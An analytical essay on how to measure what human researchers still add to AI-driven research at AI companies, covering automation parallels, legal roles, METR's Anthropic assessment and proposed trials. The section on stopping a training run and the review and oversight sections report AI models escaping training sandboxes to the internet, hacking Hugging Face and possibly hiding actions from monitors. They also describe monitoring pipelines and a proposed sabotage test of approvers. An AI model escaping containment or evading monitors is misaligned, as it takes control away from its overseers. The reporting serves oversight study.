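Taking over from an automated process requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with few actions, but after years of watching a screen may overcorrect like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm has no such preparation. And because people take over only when something unusual has happened, they need more skill than in ordinary operation, even though they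 are out of practice.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than people can and takes more into account, people can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. General Motors had a simple version of this problem at its Hamtramck plant in the 1980s. Computers there produced so much data about the robots that workers couldn't read it and make adjustments in time, according to a history by the University of Texas at Austin.

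The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Her remedies include practice on simulators and a short period of manual control in every shift.

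Not all of this applies to AI research. Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and most experiments are easy to pause. She also thinks people can be impressive problem solvers when they have enough time, and a researcher may have days to investigate a failure. Loss of skill is a more serious concern, since researchers who only approve an AI's experiments get little practice at designing their own.

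Loss of skill could also make AI look more capable than it is. Suppose a company gains 100 points a year with its researchers and would gain 70 without them, a removal loss of 30%. After several years of mostly watching, the researchers add only half as much, so the company gains 85 points a year with them. The removal loss has fallen to about 18%, so the company now passes Cotra's test, even though its AI is no better and its progress is slower.

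### How long can it run alone?

The factories suggest a measure that AI companies could adopt, *unattended running time*, which is how long a process keeps working acceptably after the last person stops helping. "Acceptably" should be defined by a number, such as three-quarters of the usual output at the usual quality. By that standard, the unattended running time is about a year for the imaginary company whose yearly progress fell from 10 points to 9, 6 and then 2 after its staff left.

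A single fault can end an unattended run, so running time depends heavily on how many faults the machines can clear themselves. Suppose a factory's staff leave at 6 pm on Friday and return at 8 am on Monday, 62 hours later. Each machine has a fault at random about once every 60 hours and then stands idle until Monday. On average, it produces about 62% of its possible weekend output. If the machine can clear nine faults out of ten by trying again, as FANUC's robots do when their cameras miss a part, it needs a person only once every 600 hours on average and produces about 95%.

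The factory's output also depends on how the machines are arranged. If 13 such machines work separately, the factory still produces 95% of its full output. If they form a single chain in which any stoppage halts the rest, it produces only about 55%. AI research resembles the separate machines when agents run many independent experiments, and it resembles the chain when one flawed result can hold up all the work that depends on it.

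A factory can also run for longer with the same robots if it stocks more metal parts, and a research company can run for longer with the same AI if people plan more experiments in advance. A claim about running time should therefore include what people prepared beforehand. It should also state the operational design domain, since FANUC's unmanned weekends apply to machining and not to everything the company does. Finally, it should give the length of a typical run, because "up to 600 hours" might describe the longest one ever.

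A company can start using this measure without dismissing anyone, which is a practical advantage over the removal loss. It could leave its research agents alone for a weekend and then for a week, and record what ended each run. The results wouldn't show what would happen after a year, since even a factory that runs well for 25 days may still need someone on the 26th.

### Where research differs from a factory

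Lights-out operation depends on a factory making the same thing again and again. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* calls it easy for simple mass production of a standard product on a fixed schedule, but harder as products become more complex and come in more versions. In the 1980s IBM built a lights-out plant in Texas to make computer keyboards, but its fixed tooling couldn't handle variation in the product. Apple's highly automated Macintosh factory in California closed in 1992. An engineer who had argued with Steve Jobs about the plant told *Assembly* that it couldn't adjust as components became smaller.

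AI research aims to produce something that nobody has made before, and each discovery can change how the next experiment should work. It therefore has more in common with designing a factory than with running one. Automated production lines are weak evidence that machines could do such research, because people did most of the design. Xiaomi may be a partial exception. According to All About Industries, Lei says the software that controls the company's phone factory detects and solves problems and helps improve the production process. But this is the founder's own account, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement would continue without engineers.

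Maintenance may be easier to automate in AI research than in factories. A robot with a worn gripper needs a new part, and usually a person has to fit it. When an agent's code fails, the agent or another copy of it can often rewrite and rerun the code. OpenAI's agents already do some infrastructure work without help. People would still have to replace broken chips, unless robots learned to do it.

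Manufacturers and AI companies also differ in their reasons for keeping the last few people. Enno de Boer, who leads McKinsey's manufacturing work, told Assembly that eliminating the last 30% of a factory's human operators is "inherently expensive". Each factory has to buy its own robots and fit them to its own products, while a worker who can load components fast enough for the machines costs little by comparison. In AI research, a company that taught its agents a task could copy the skill to all of them at almost no cost. People also slow AI agents down far more than they slow factory machines, since Claude sessions at Anthropic already spend most of their time waiting for people. An AI company could therefore have good reason to automate the last few tasks even if a manufacturer would not.

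## Which human roles might remain by choice or by law?

Even if AI systems could do all of a company's research, people might keep some roles for reasons other than output. A company may want someone who can stop a dangerous experiment, and legislators may want someone a court can hold responsible. The public might accept the release of a very powerful model only if people had made the decision. Some researchers may prefer to keep doing research. Human checks that save a company more than they cost should disappear once AI is reliable enough, but roles that exist for accountability could last however good AI becomes.

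### Inventors, authors and directors

Only a human can be an inventor under American patent law. Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, challenged this by naming his system DABUS as the sole inventor on two patent applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being.

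The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its guidance on AI in November 2025. The new document, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), applies one standard to all inventions, whether or not anyone used AI. The standard is conception, which American courts define as forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in one's mind. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025), the office likens AI systems to laboratory equipment. A researcher can therefore use AI and still be the inventor.

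How much a person must contribute to count as an inventor is less clear. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) reports that under the US patent office's 2024 guidance, giving an AI system a problem or a general goal did not amount to conception. The office has since withdrawn that guidance, and Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) suggests that recognising a valuable AI output and pursuing it may now be enough. Setting a goal alone would probably still not be enough, because a person who sets a goal doesn't yet have an idea of the complete invention.

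These rules limit what a company can own without restricting the research its AI can do. If Claude invented a better training method that no person had conceived, Anthropic could start using it immediately but couldn't validly patent it in the United States. Filing first in a country that accepted an AI inventor wouldn't help, because an American application that relies on an earlier foreign one still can't name an AI, according to Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). Anthropic could keep the method secret, or it could have a researcher study Claude's results until she had a plausible claim to be the inventor. She would be doing this to meet the patent office's requirements, and the research would go just as fast without her.

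Journals and conferences have similar rules about authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and integrity. ICLR, a leading AI conference, required authors at its 2026 meeting to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for everything they submitted. Editors and organisers are free to change such rules, and in October 2025 a group at Stanford ran a conference, Agents4Science, that required the main author of every paper to be an AI system. An AI company can also use a discovery without publishing it, so authorship rules can hardly slow its research.

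Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law requires every director to be a human being. The directors are responsible for how the company is run, but they don't have to approve individual experiments. A board could meet four times a year and leave the research to AI systems in between. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, its employees or outside experts. It is unclear whether this protection would cover reports from an AI system, so a careful board might employ a few people to vouch for the AI's reports.

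### Audits in Illinois and oversight in Europe

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build frontier models. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) closely resembles laws in California and New York, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit as the main difference. A large developer must hire a third party each year to independently audit its compliance. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

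The act also covers models that a company uses only internally. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), each large developer has to publish a safety framework that addresses, among other things, the risks from internal use of its frontier models. A company that let its agents run its research would therefore have to plan for those risks even if it released nothing. But neither the framework nor the yearly audit requires anyone to approve an experiment, and an audit could proceed without delaying the research unless its findings made the company change its methods.

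More directly, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. If a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

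Article 14 hardly applies to AI research, however. The act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and policing but not AI research. The act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development that takes place before a system goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company could develop a hiring system without human researchers, as long as employers could overrule the finished product. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

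None of these rules requires a person to approve an AI company's experiments. People who approve them today do so mainly because their companies gave them that job.

### Stopping a training run

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models exploited a configuration error during training and reached the live internet. OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and internal use of these models on 1 October.

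OpenAI had already paused some training earlier in the year after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

If all of OpenAI's research had stopped for the 11 days, the company would have lost 3% of a year's work. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the pause covered only the most capable models. The power to pause research has little effect on its average pace when people use it this rarely, but it matters a great deal during a pause.

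AI helped end the pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before training resumed. An AI system could in principle also have decided when the defences were good enough, but it might well have been closely related to the model that had escaped, which is a good reason to leave that decision to people.

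People can stop AI agents from doing harm only if they learn of it in time. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its newer monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have left ample time for someone to intervene. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

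Companies also leave the decision to release a model to people. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations can inform a cycle of tests and fixes before developers decide. The results aren't enough to make the decision, because models may behave differently outside the tests. Someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and most of that risk falls on people outside the company. AI might estimate the risk better than any executive, but many people would still object to an AI system accepting it on their behalf. Neither safety tests before release nor a refusal to release a model has to slow research.

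### Fifty cases a week

People at Anthropic review only a tiny fraction of what its agents do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks their actions in advance, and a second automated system examines the records afterwards. Mint reports that the second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

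According to Business Today, one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. Of these, 50 cases a week reach a person, or one for every one to two million transcripts. If each case took two hours, two or three people could handle all 50. Anthropic would need more than 400 people to spend ten minutes on each of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week.

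This human review takes place after the agents have acted, so ending it wouldn't slow Anthropic's research, at least until something went badly wrong. The reviewers are there for safety, and how much safety they provide depends on the automated systems that choose their cases. If those systems overlooked one kind of misbehaviour, the reviewers could read 2,600 cases in a year without seeing it. Giving them 50 random transcripts a week as well would help only with common problems. They would probably notice a fault that affected one transcript in 100 within a few weeks, but they would take almost 400 years on average to see one that affected one transcript in a million.

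### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators are there mainly for accountability, since they can tell the public about risks a company might prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit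 reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR previously had weaker rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely entirely on the report under review, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

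OpenAI was still finalising contracts with evaluators in October, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Both companies' pledges are voluntary, and the evaluators may not be fully independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay one evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties.

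METR's rights at Anthropic cover access and publication, so research could continue at full speed while METR wrote a highly critical report. If the six evaluators left, Anthropic's models would improve just as quickly, but the public would know less about the models.

### Running the removal test twice

The removal test can be misleading when a rule requires a human role. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every large experiment. If all the people left, these experiments would stop because nobody could approve them. The removal loss would be 100% even if the approver had only ever signed the approvals.

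The solution is to run the test twice, once with the rule in force and once with it lifted. The first run shows what would happen under current law, and the second shows whether the people contribute anything other than their approval.

Dogwood is an imaginary company whose AI systems can plan and carry out a large experiment in four weeks. Each experiment depends on the one before, so the company can complete 13 a year. The table shows how many useful results it would get with each of four approvers.

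| What the approver does | Rule in force, people present | Rule lifted, people present | Rule lifted, people gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything within a minute | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Signs everything after two weeks | 8.7 | 13 | 13 |
| Refuses three useful experiments a year as too dangerous | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Refuses three experiments a year that would fail and ruin three others | 10 | 10 | 7 |

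With the rule in force and the people gone, the number is zero in every row.

Dogwood's research is automated in substance, even though the law requires a person to approve each experiment. The approver signs within a minute and never changes a decision, so removing the requirement would not affect the results. At one minute per signature, one clerk working 2,000 hours a year could approve 120,000 experiments.

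If approval takes two weeks, people still add nothing to the research, but they slow it down enough that Dogwood completes a third fewer experiments than its AI systems could. The approver who refuses dangerous experiments cuts the number of experiments by almost a quarter and also influences what the company discovers. In both cases it would be fair to say that AI *could* do all of Dogwood's research, but not that the research is fully automated.

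The fourth approver is doing research. She recognises experiments that will fail when the AI systems don't, and without her the company would lose 30% of its useful results, so Dogwood would fail Cotra's test even if the rule were lifted. The job title and the law are the same in all four cases, so you can't tell from either whether an approver matters to the research.

A fixed delay also reduces research output by a larger share as AI gets faster. If Dogwood's systems needed only two days for an experiment, they could complete about 182 a year without the rule. With a two-week wait before each experiment, they would complete about 23, a loss of seven-eighths. Dogwood could reduce the loss by running unrelated experiments while it waited, but it would also have a much stronger reason to lobby against the rule.

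### How much involvement should a law require?

Governments could require people to stay involved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists "whether to mandate minimum levels of human involvement" among the decisions policymakers may face, and argues that they need better data to make it. The paper doesn't recommend a minimum or say how to define one.

The effect of a law requiring human oversight would depend heavily on how it defined oversight. If the law set a minimum number of working hours, a company could comply by paying people to read reports that nobody acted on. If it required signatures, the company could hire someone like Dogwood's one-minute approver. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, someone who signs proposals she doesn't understand provides no oversight.

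The paper also proposes that companies keep a list of the actions their AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including no approval. A regulator could use the list to see whether people still control important actions, such as starting a large training run, or only trivial ones.

A list wouldn't show whether the approvers were paying attention. An approver who has signed 500 proposals in a row may have seen nothing worth refusing, or she may be willing to sign anything. The company could find out by adapting another of the paper's proposals, a controlled experiment in which an AI system is told to sabotage the research and the company measures how often its oversight catches the attempts. If 20 of the next 500 proposals contained deliberate sabotage and the approver refused 15 of them, her approval would clearly be a useful check. If she signed all 20, the company would not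 have human control over the research, even though a human had approved every proposal.

### Is research under a veto fully automated?

One view is that research can be fully automated even if people can veto it. A lift is automatic even though anyone inside can press the emergency stop, because pressing it isn't part of carrying people between floors. Likewise, AI does all the research at a company where people can only veto it. This view also makes the law harder to evade. If a veto disqualified a company, it could avoid any law that applied only to fully automated research by hiring one person to sign off.

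The other view is that a process isn't fully automated while it needs anyone's permission. Mint's strict description of AL5, the top level of the scale Anthropic uses, fits this view. The difference between the two views also matters for safety, because people who can stop a training run keep some control even if the research would barely slow down without them.

The first view is better for judging what AI can do, and the second for judging who is in control. A company subject to an effective human veto could truthfully say that AI does all its research work if it also disclosed who could stop the work, how long approval took and how often people refused it.

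A veto may have a large effect even if nobody has used it for years. Dogwood's AI systems might have learned which experiments the approver would refuse and stopped proposing them. She would then sign everything within a minute, and lifting the rule for a month might change nothing. The dangerous experiments would return only after the systems had learned that nobody would refuse them, so the second run of the test has to last long enough for them to learn this.

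## How could one measure what human researchers still add?

The removal test requires knowing how fast AI systems would make progress alone, which hardly anyone has measured. Most published studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they show what AI adds to people, F(H, A) against F(H, 0). The removal loss depends instead on F(H, A) against F(0, A).

METR's 2025 trial with software developers is typical. IBM's article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes how 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. With AI they took 19% longer, although they had expected to be 24% faster and still believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster. The models are long out of date, and the slowdown probably is too. But the trial didn't test AI without a developer, so even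 a tenfold speed-up wouldn't have shown whether AI still needed one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of research at an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

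Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate took the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic declined a few requests for data.

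METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

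The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

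Anthropic's estimates are similar but mostly a little lower. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document published with the model) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz points out that progress across the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate. An outsider who tested only released models could therefore miss the acceleration. METR's next report, published by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November, has the same limit because it evaluates public models.

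Anthropic had also told the public less than it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development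 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it calls very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In October, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which The Indian Express notes is double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company. METR had criticised an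 earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

METR also asked what the AI systems had done by themselves. Employees told it that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR found no highly significant contribution to the main stages of training that AI had made fully autonomously. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised this finding in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This finding is the assessment's most direct evidence of what people add, and it suggests that they still add a lot. It isn't conclusive, because agents that always work with a researcher get few chances to show what they could do without one.

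The public can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

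### What a doubled pace leaves open

METR's estimates give a rough figure for how much Anthropic's progress would slow without its AI. Suppose its models used to gain 100 points a year and now gain 200, and AI accounts for 80 of the extra 100 points. Without AI they would gain 120, which is 40% slower. If AI still accounted for 80% of the speedup, the slowdown would be 18% if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and 53% if it were 3 times as fast. These figures are slightly too low if AI was already helping before October 2025.

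None of them measures how much progress would be lost by removing the human researchers. If the pace is 200 points, Anthropic's AI systems alone might gain 150, which would just pass Cotra's test, or they might gain nothing after the first few weeks. Parity would require them to gain more than 120.

METR's estimates help to judge the employees' claims. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, researchers who worked 12 times as fast would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, whereas an increase from 120 to 200 points implies researchers who work about 2.5 times as fast. Kwa (2026) derived the same central estimate from the growth in Anthropic's code, although his estimate is for an earlier quarter and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

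### Nine agents and two researchers

In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%. This comparison seems to measure what human researchers still add, because the agents worked without people.

If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours, 800 against 80. But the difference in cost may have been small. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour, and 80 hours of researchers' time at $200 an hour would cost $16,000.

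A more important limitation is that the experiment compared human researchers with AI agents but did not test a mixed team. It shows parity on this one problem, since the agents alone did better than the researchers alone. The removal loss would depend on how well the two could have done together. No team could close more than 100% of the gap, so the loss on this measure could be at most 3%.

That limit comes from the scoring, though, and may have little to do with how much the people contribute. A researcher on the team might have foreseen that the agents' result wouldn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and steered the agents towards a method that closed only 80% of the gap but worked on the larger models. Her contribution would then have lowered the score.

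A better version would add a mixed team and score all the results on a larger model that no team had used. It would also have to specify what "the same budget" means. If the mixed and AI-only teams each had $18,000 of computing, and the two researchers' salaries were not counted, the comparison would show what the researchers contributed. If the AI-only team got another $16,000 of computing to match those salaries, it would show whether the researchers contributed more than the same money spent on computing.

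### When a human partner stops helping

Chess players have made this kind of comparison for decades, and in 2005 people clearly added something to what computers could do. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) an online tournament that year that allowed any combination of people and machines. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a specialised chess computer. Two American amateurs with three computers won, against opponents that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill in getting their computers to examine positions deeply.

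Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse. In correspondence chess, which allows players to use programs, nearly all top-level games end in draws. A player might still understand a position better than the program, but the result can't show this if the game would have been drawn anyway.

Even in chess, it is hard to prove that a person adds nothing. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, an advantage of 10 points means an expected score of about 51.4%. Detecting such an advantage reliably would take roughly 9,500 games, assuming no draws. After 100 games, one could say only that the person's contribution was probably not large. AI companies can't repeat a year of research 9,500 times, so at most they could hope to show that people's contribution is below some stated size.

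*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern in other fields by combining 106 experiments that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI improved performance where people alone were better than AI, but adding people reduced it where AI alone was better.

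Later trials in medicine have looked for ways to avoid this harm. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 doctors working on difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), an AI system and the doctor compared their separate opinions. The doctors did better than with conventional resources, but not significantly better than the AI alone.

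These results are only weak evidence about AI research. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined involved choosing from a limited set of answers, such as classifying an image. Combinations of people and AI did relatively better in the smaller number of experiments that involved creating something, and research involves both kinds of task. The experimenters also chose the cases and told the AI what to do, which is part of what people might still contribute to AI research.

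### A randomised trial

Suppose an AI company takes 252 problems that its researchers plan to work on and sorts them into 126 pairs of similar ones. For each pair, a coin toss assigns one problem to agents working alone and the other to agents and researchers working as they normally would. Each project gets six weeks and the same computing power.

At the end, every team recommends one change to the company's training methods. Staff test each change in a new training run, on a larger model than any team has used, without knowing which kind of team proposed it. They record how much the change improves the model. The removal loss is the percentage by which the average gain from the AI-only projects falls short of the average gain from the mixed projects. If the AI-only projects average 0.6 points and the mixed projects average 0.8, the loss is 25%.

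The trial has to be this large because research projects differ widely in value. A trial with 126 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a 25% loss if the standard deviation of the gains equals their average and the gains within pairs have a correlation of 0.5. With 20 pairs, the chance would be about 20%.

The trial's main weakness is that people drew up the list of problems, so it would measure what researchers add once a project has begun, but not what they add by choosing it. To measure that, the company could let agents choose the problems in some research areas and people in others. But a company might have only ten such areas, far too few for a reliable comparison.

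The trial could also miss rare discoveries. If one project in 200 leads to a breakthrough, there is a better than even chance that none of the 126 mixed projects will produce one. If people contribute mainly by recognising breakthroughs, a trial without one would make them look less useful than they are.

### What happens without a correction

Companies already record many of the occasions when people step in. Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting Claude, redirecting it or taking over from it less and less often for a year. This could mean that Claude needs less help, or that busy people are paying less attention. The number of interventions therefore doesn't show how much they matter.

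A company can measure directly what people add to an AI agent's work by saving the agent's state just before a person corrects it, then running two copies from that point, one with the correction and one without. Suppose it does this for 200 randomly chosen corrections, and the uncorrected copy gets the same result equally quickly in 140 cases, takes longer in 40, and fails in 20. Then 70 per cent of the corrections made no difference. The company could estimate the value of the rest from the extra computing time and the cost of the failures.

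One can't measure the total effect of human help by simply adding up the effects of single interventions. Two researchers might both be about to point out the same mistake. Leaving out one comment would change nothing, but leaving out both could ruin the experiment. The uncorrected copy should therefore run to the end of the project without further help.

A count of interventions might leave out some of the most important human contributions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days. A log of corrections could show no human help, but someone had to notice the problem and decide that it deserved attention. The company could test whether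 agents can do this too by leaving them to discover such problems themselves.

### Withdrawing staff in stages

A company could also reduce its research staff in steps, for example by moving a random half of a department to other work for three months, then half of those who remain. It could reverse a step if progress slowed too much.

The hard part is predicting what would happen with no staff at all. The table shows two imaginary companies, Elm and Fir, with their usual pace set to 100. If h is the share of staff still at work, Elm's pace is 100 × h^0.08 and Fir's is 65 + 35 × h^0.25.

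| Staff at work | Elm's pace | Fir's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| 25% | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| 10% | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| None | 0 | 65 |

No realistic measurement could tell Elm and Fir apart even if each had only a tenth of its staff, yet without any people Elm would stop and Fir would lose 35%. A company can learn how many people are surplus by withdrawing staff in stages, but it can learn whether it could do without all of them only by removing everyone who remains. It could try this on a small scale by leaving one self-contained research area without people for six months, though that area could still draw on the work of researchers elsewhere.

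### Do high salaries show that researchers matter?

If an AI company pays a researcher $2 million a year, it presumably expects her to be worth at least that much. In the earlier example, where a point of progress was worth $500 million, her salary implies a marginal product of at least 0.004 points.

A researcher's pay can rise while her contribution falls. If a point became worth $5 billion and she added only 0.001 points, the company could pay her up to $5 million, more than double her earlier pay, even though she contributed a quarter as much. A company might also pay her to keep her from joining a rival, or because it expects her to be useful in a few years.

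A better guide is what the company would give up to hire another researcher. If it would rather spend $2 million on computing power, it believes the researcher would add less to progress than the extra chips would, however much that progress is worth. This comparison still only covers one additional researcher, not the whole staff.

### Fourteen metrics for automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The paper also covers safety and oversight, so not all the metrics are meant to show what people add. Several could help, but each has a weakness for this purpose.

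| Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | What each achieves on the same task | Without both an AI-only and a mixed group, they can't give the removal loss |
| Staff surveys | Where people think AI helps them | People misjudge their own gains |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks they still do | An hour may be vital or wasted |
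| Number of researchers | Whether the company still wants more | It may grow while each person adds less |
| Capital share of research spending | How spending shifts from people to computing | It also changes with the price of chips |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make them | People may approve whatever AI suggests |

Human researchers can be essential to progress even when the capital share is high. Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on computing power and $1 billion on researchers, a capital share of 90%. In a common economic model, progress is proportional to people^0.1 × computing^0.9. Losing half the researchers would then slow progress by 7%, and losing all of them would stop it rather than slow it by a tenth.

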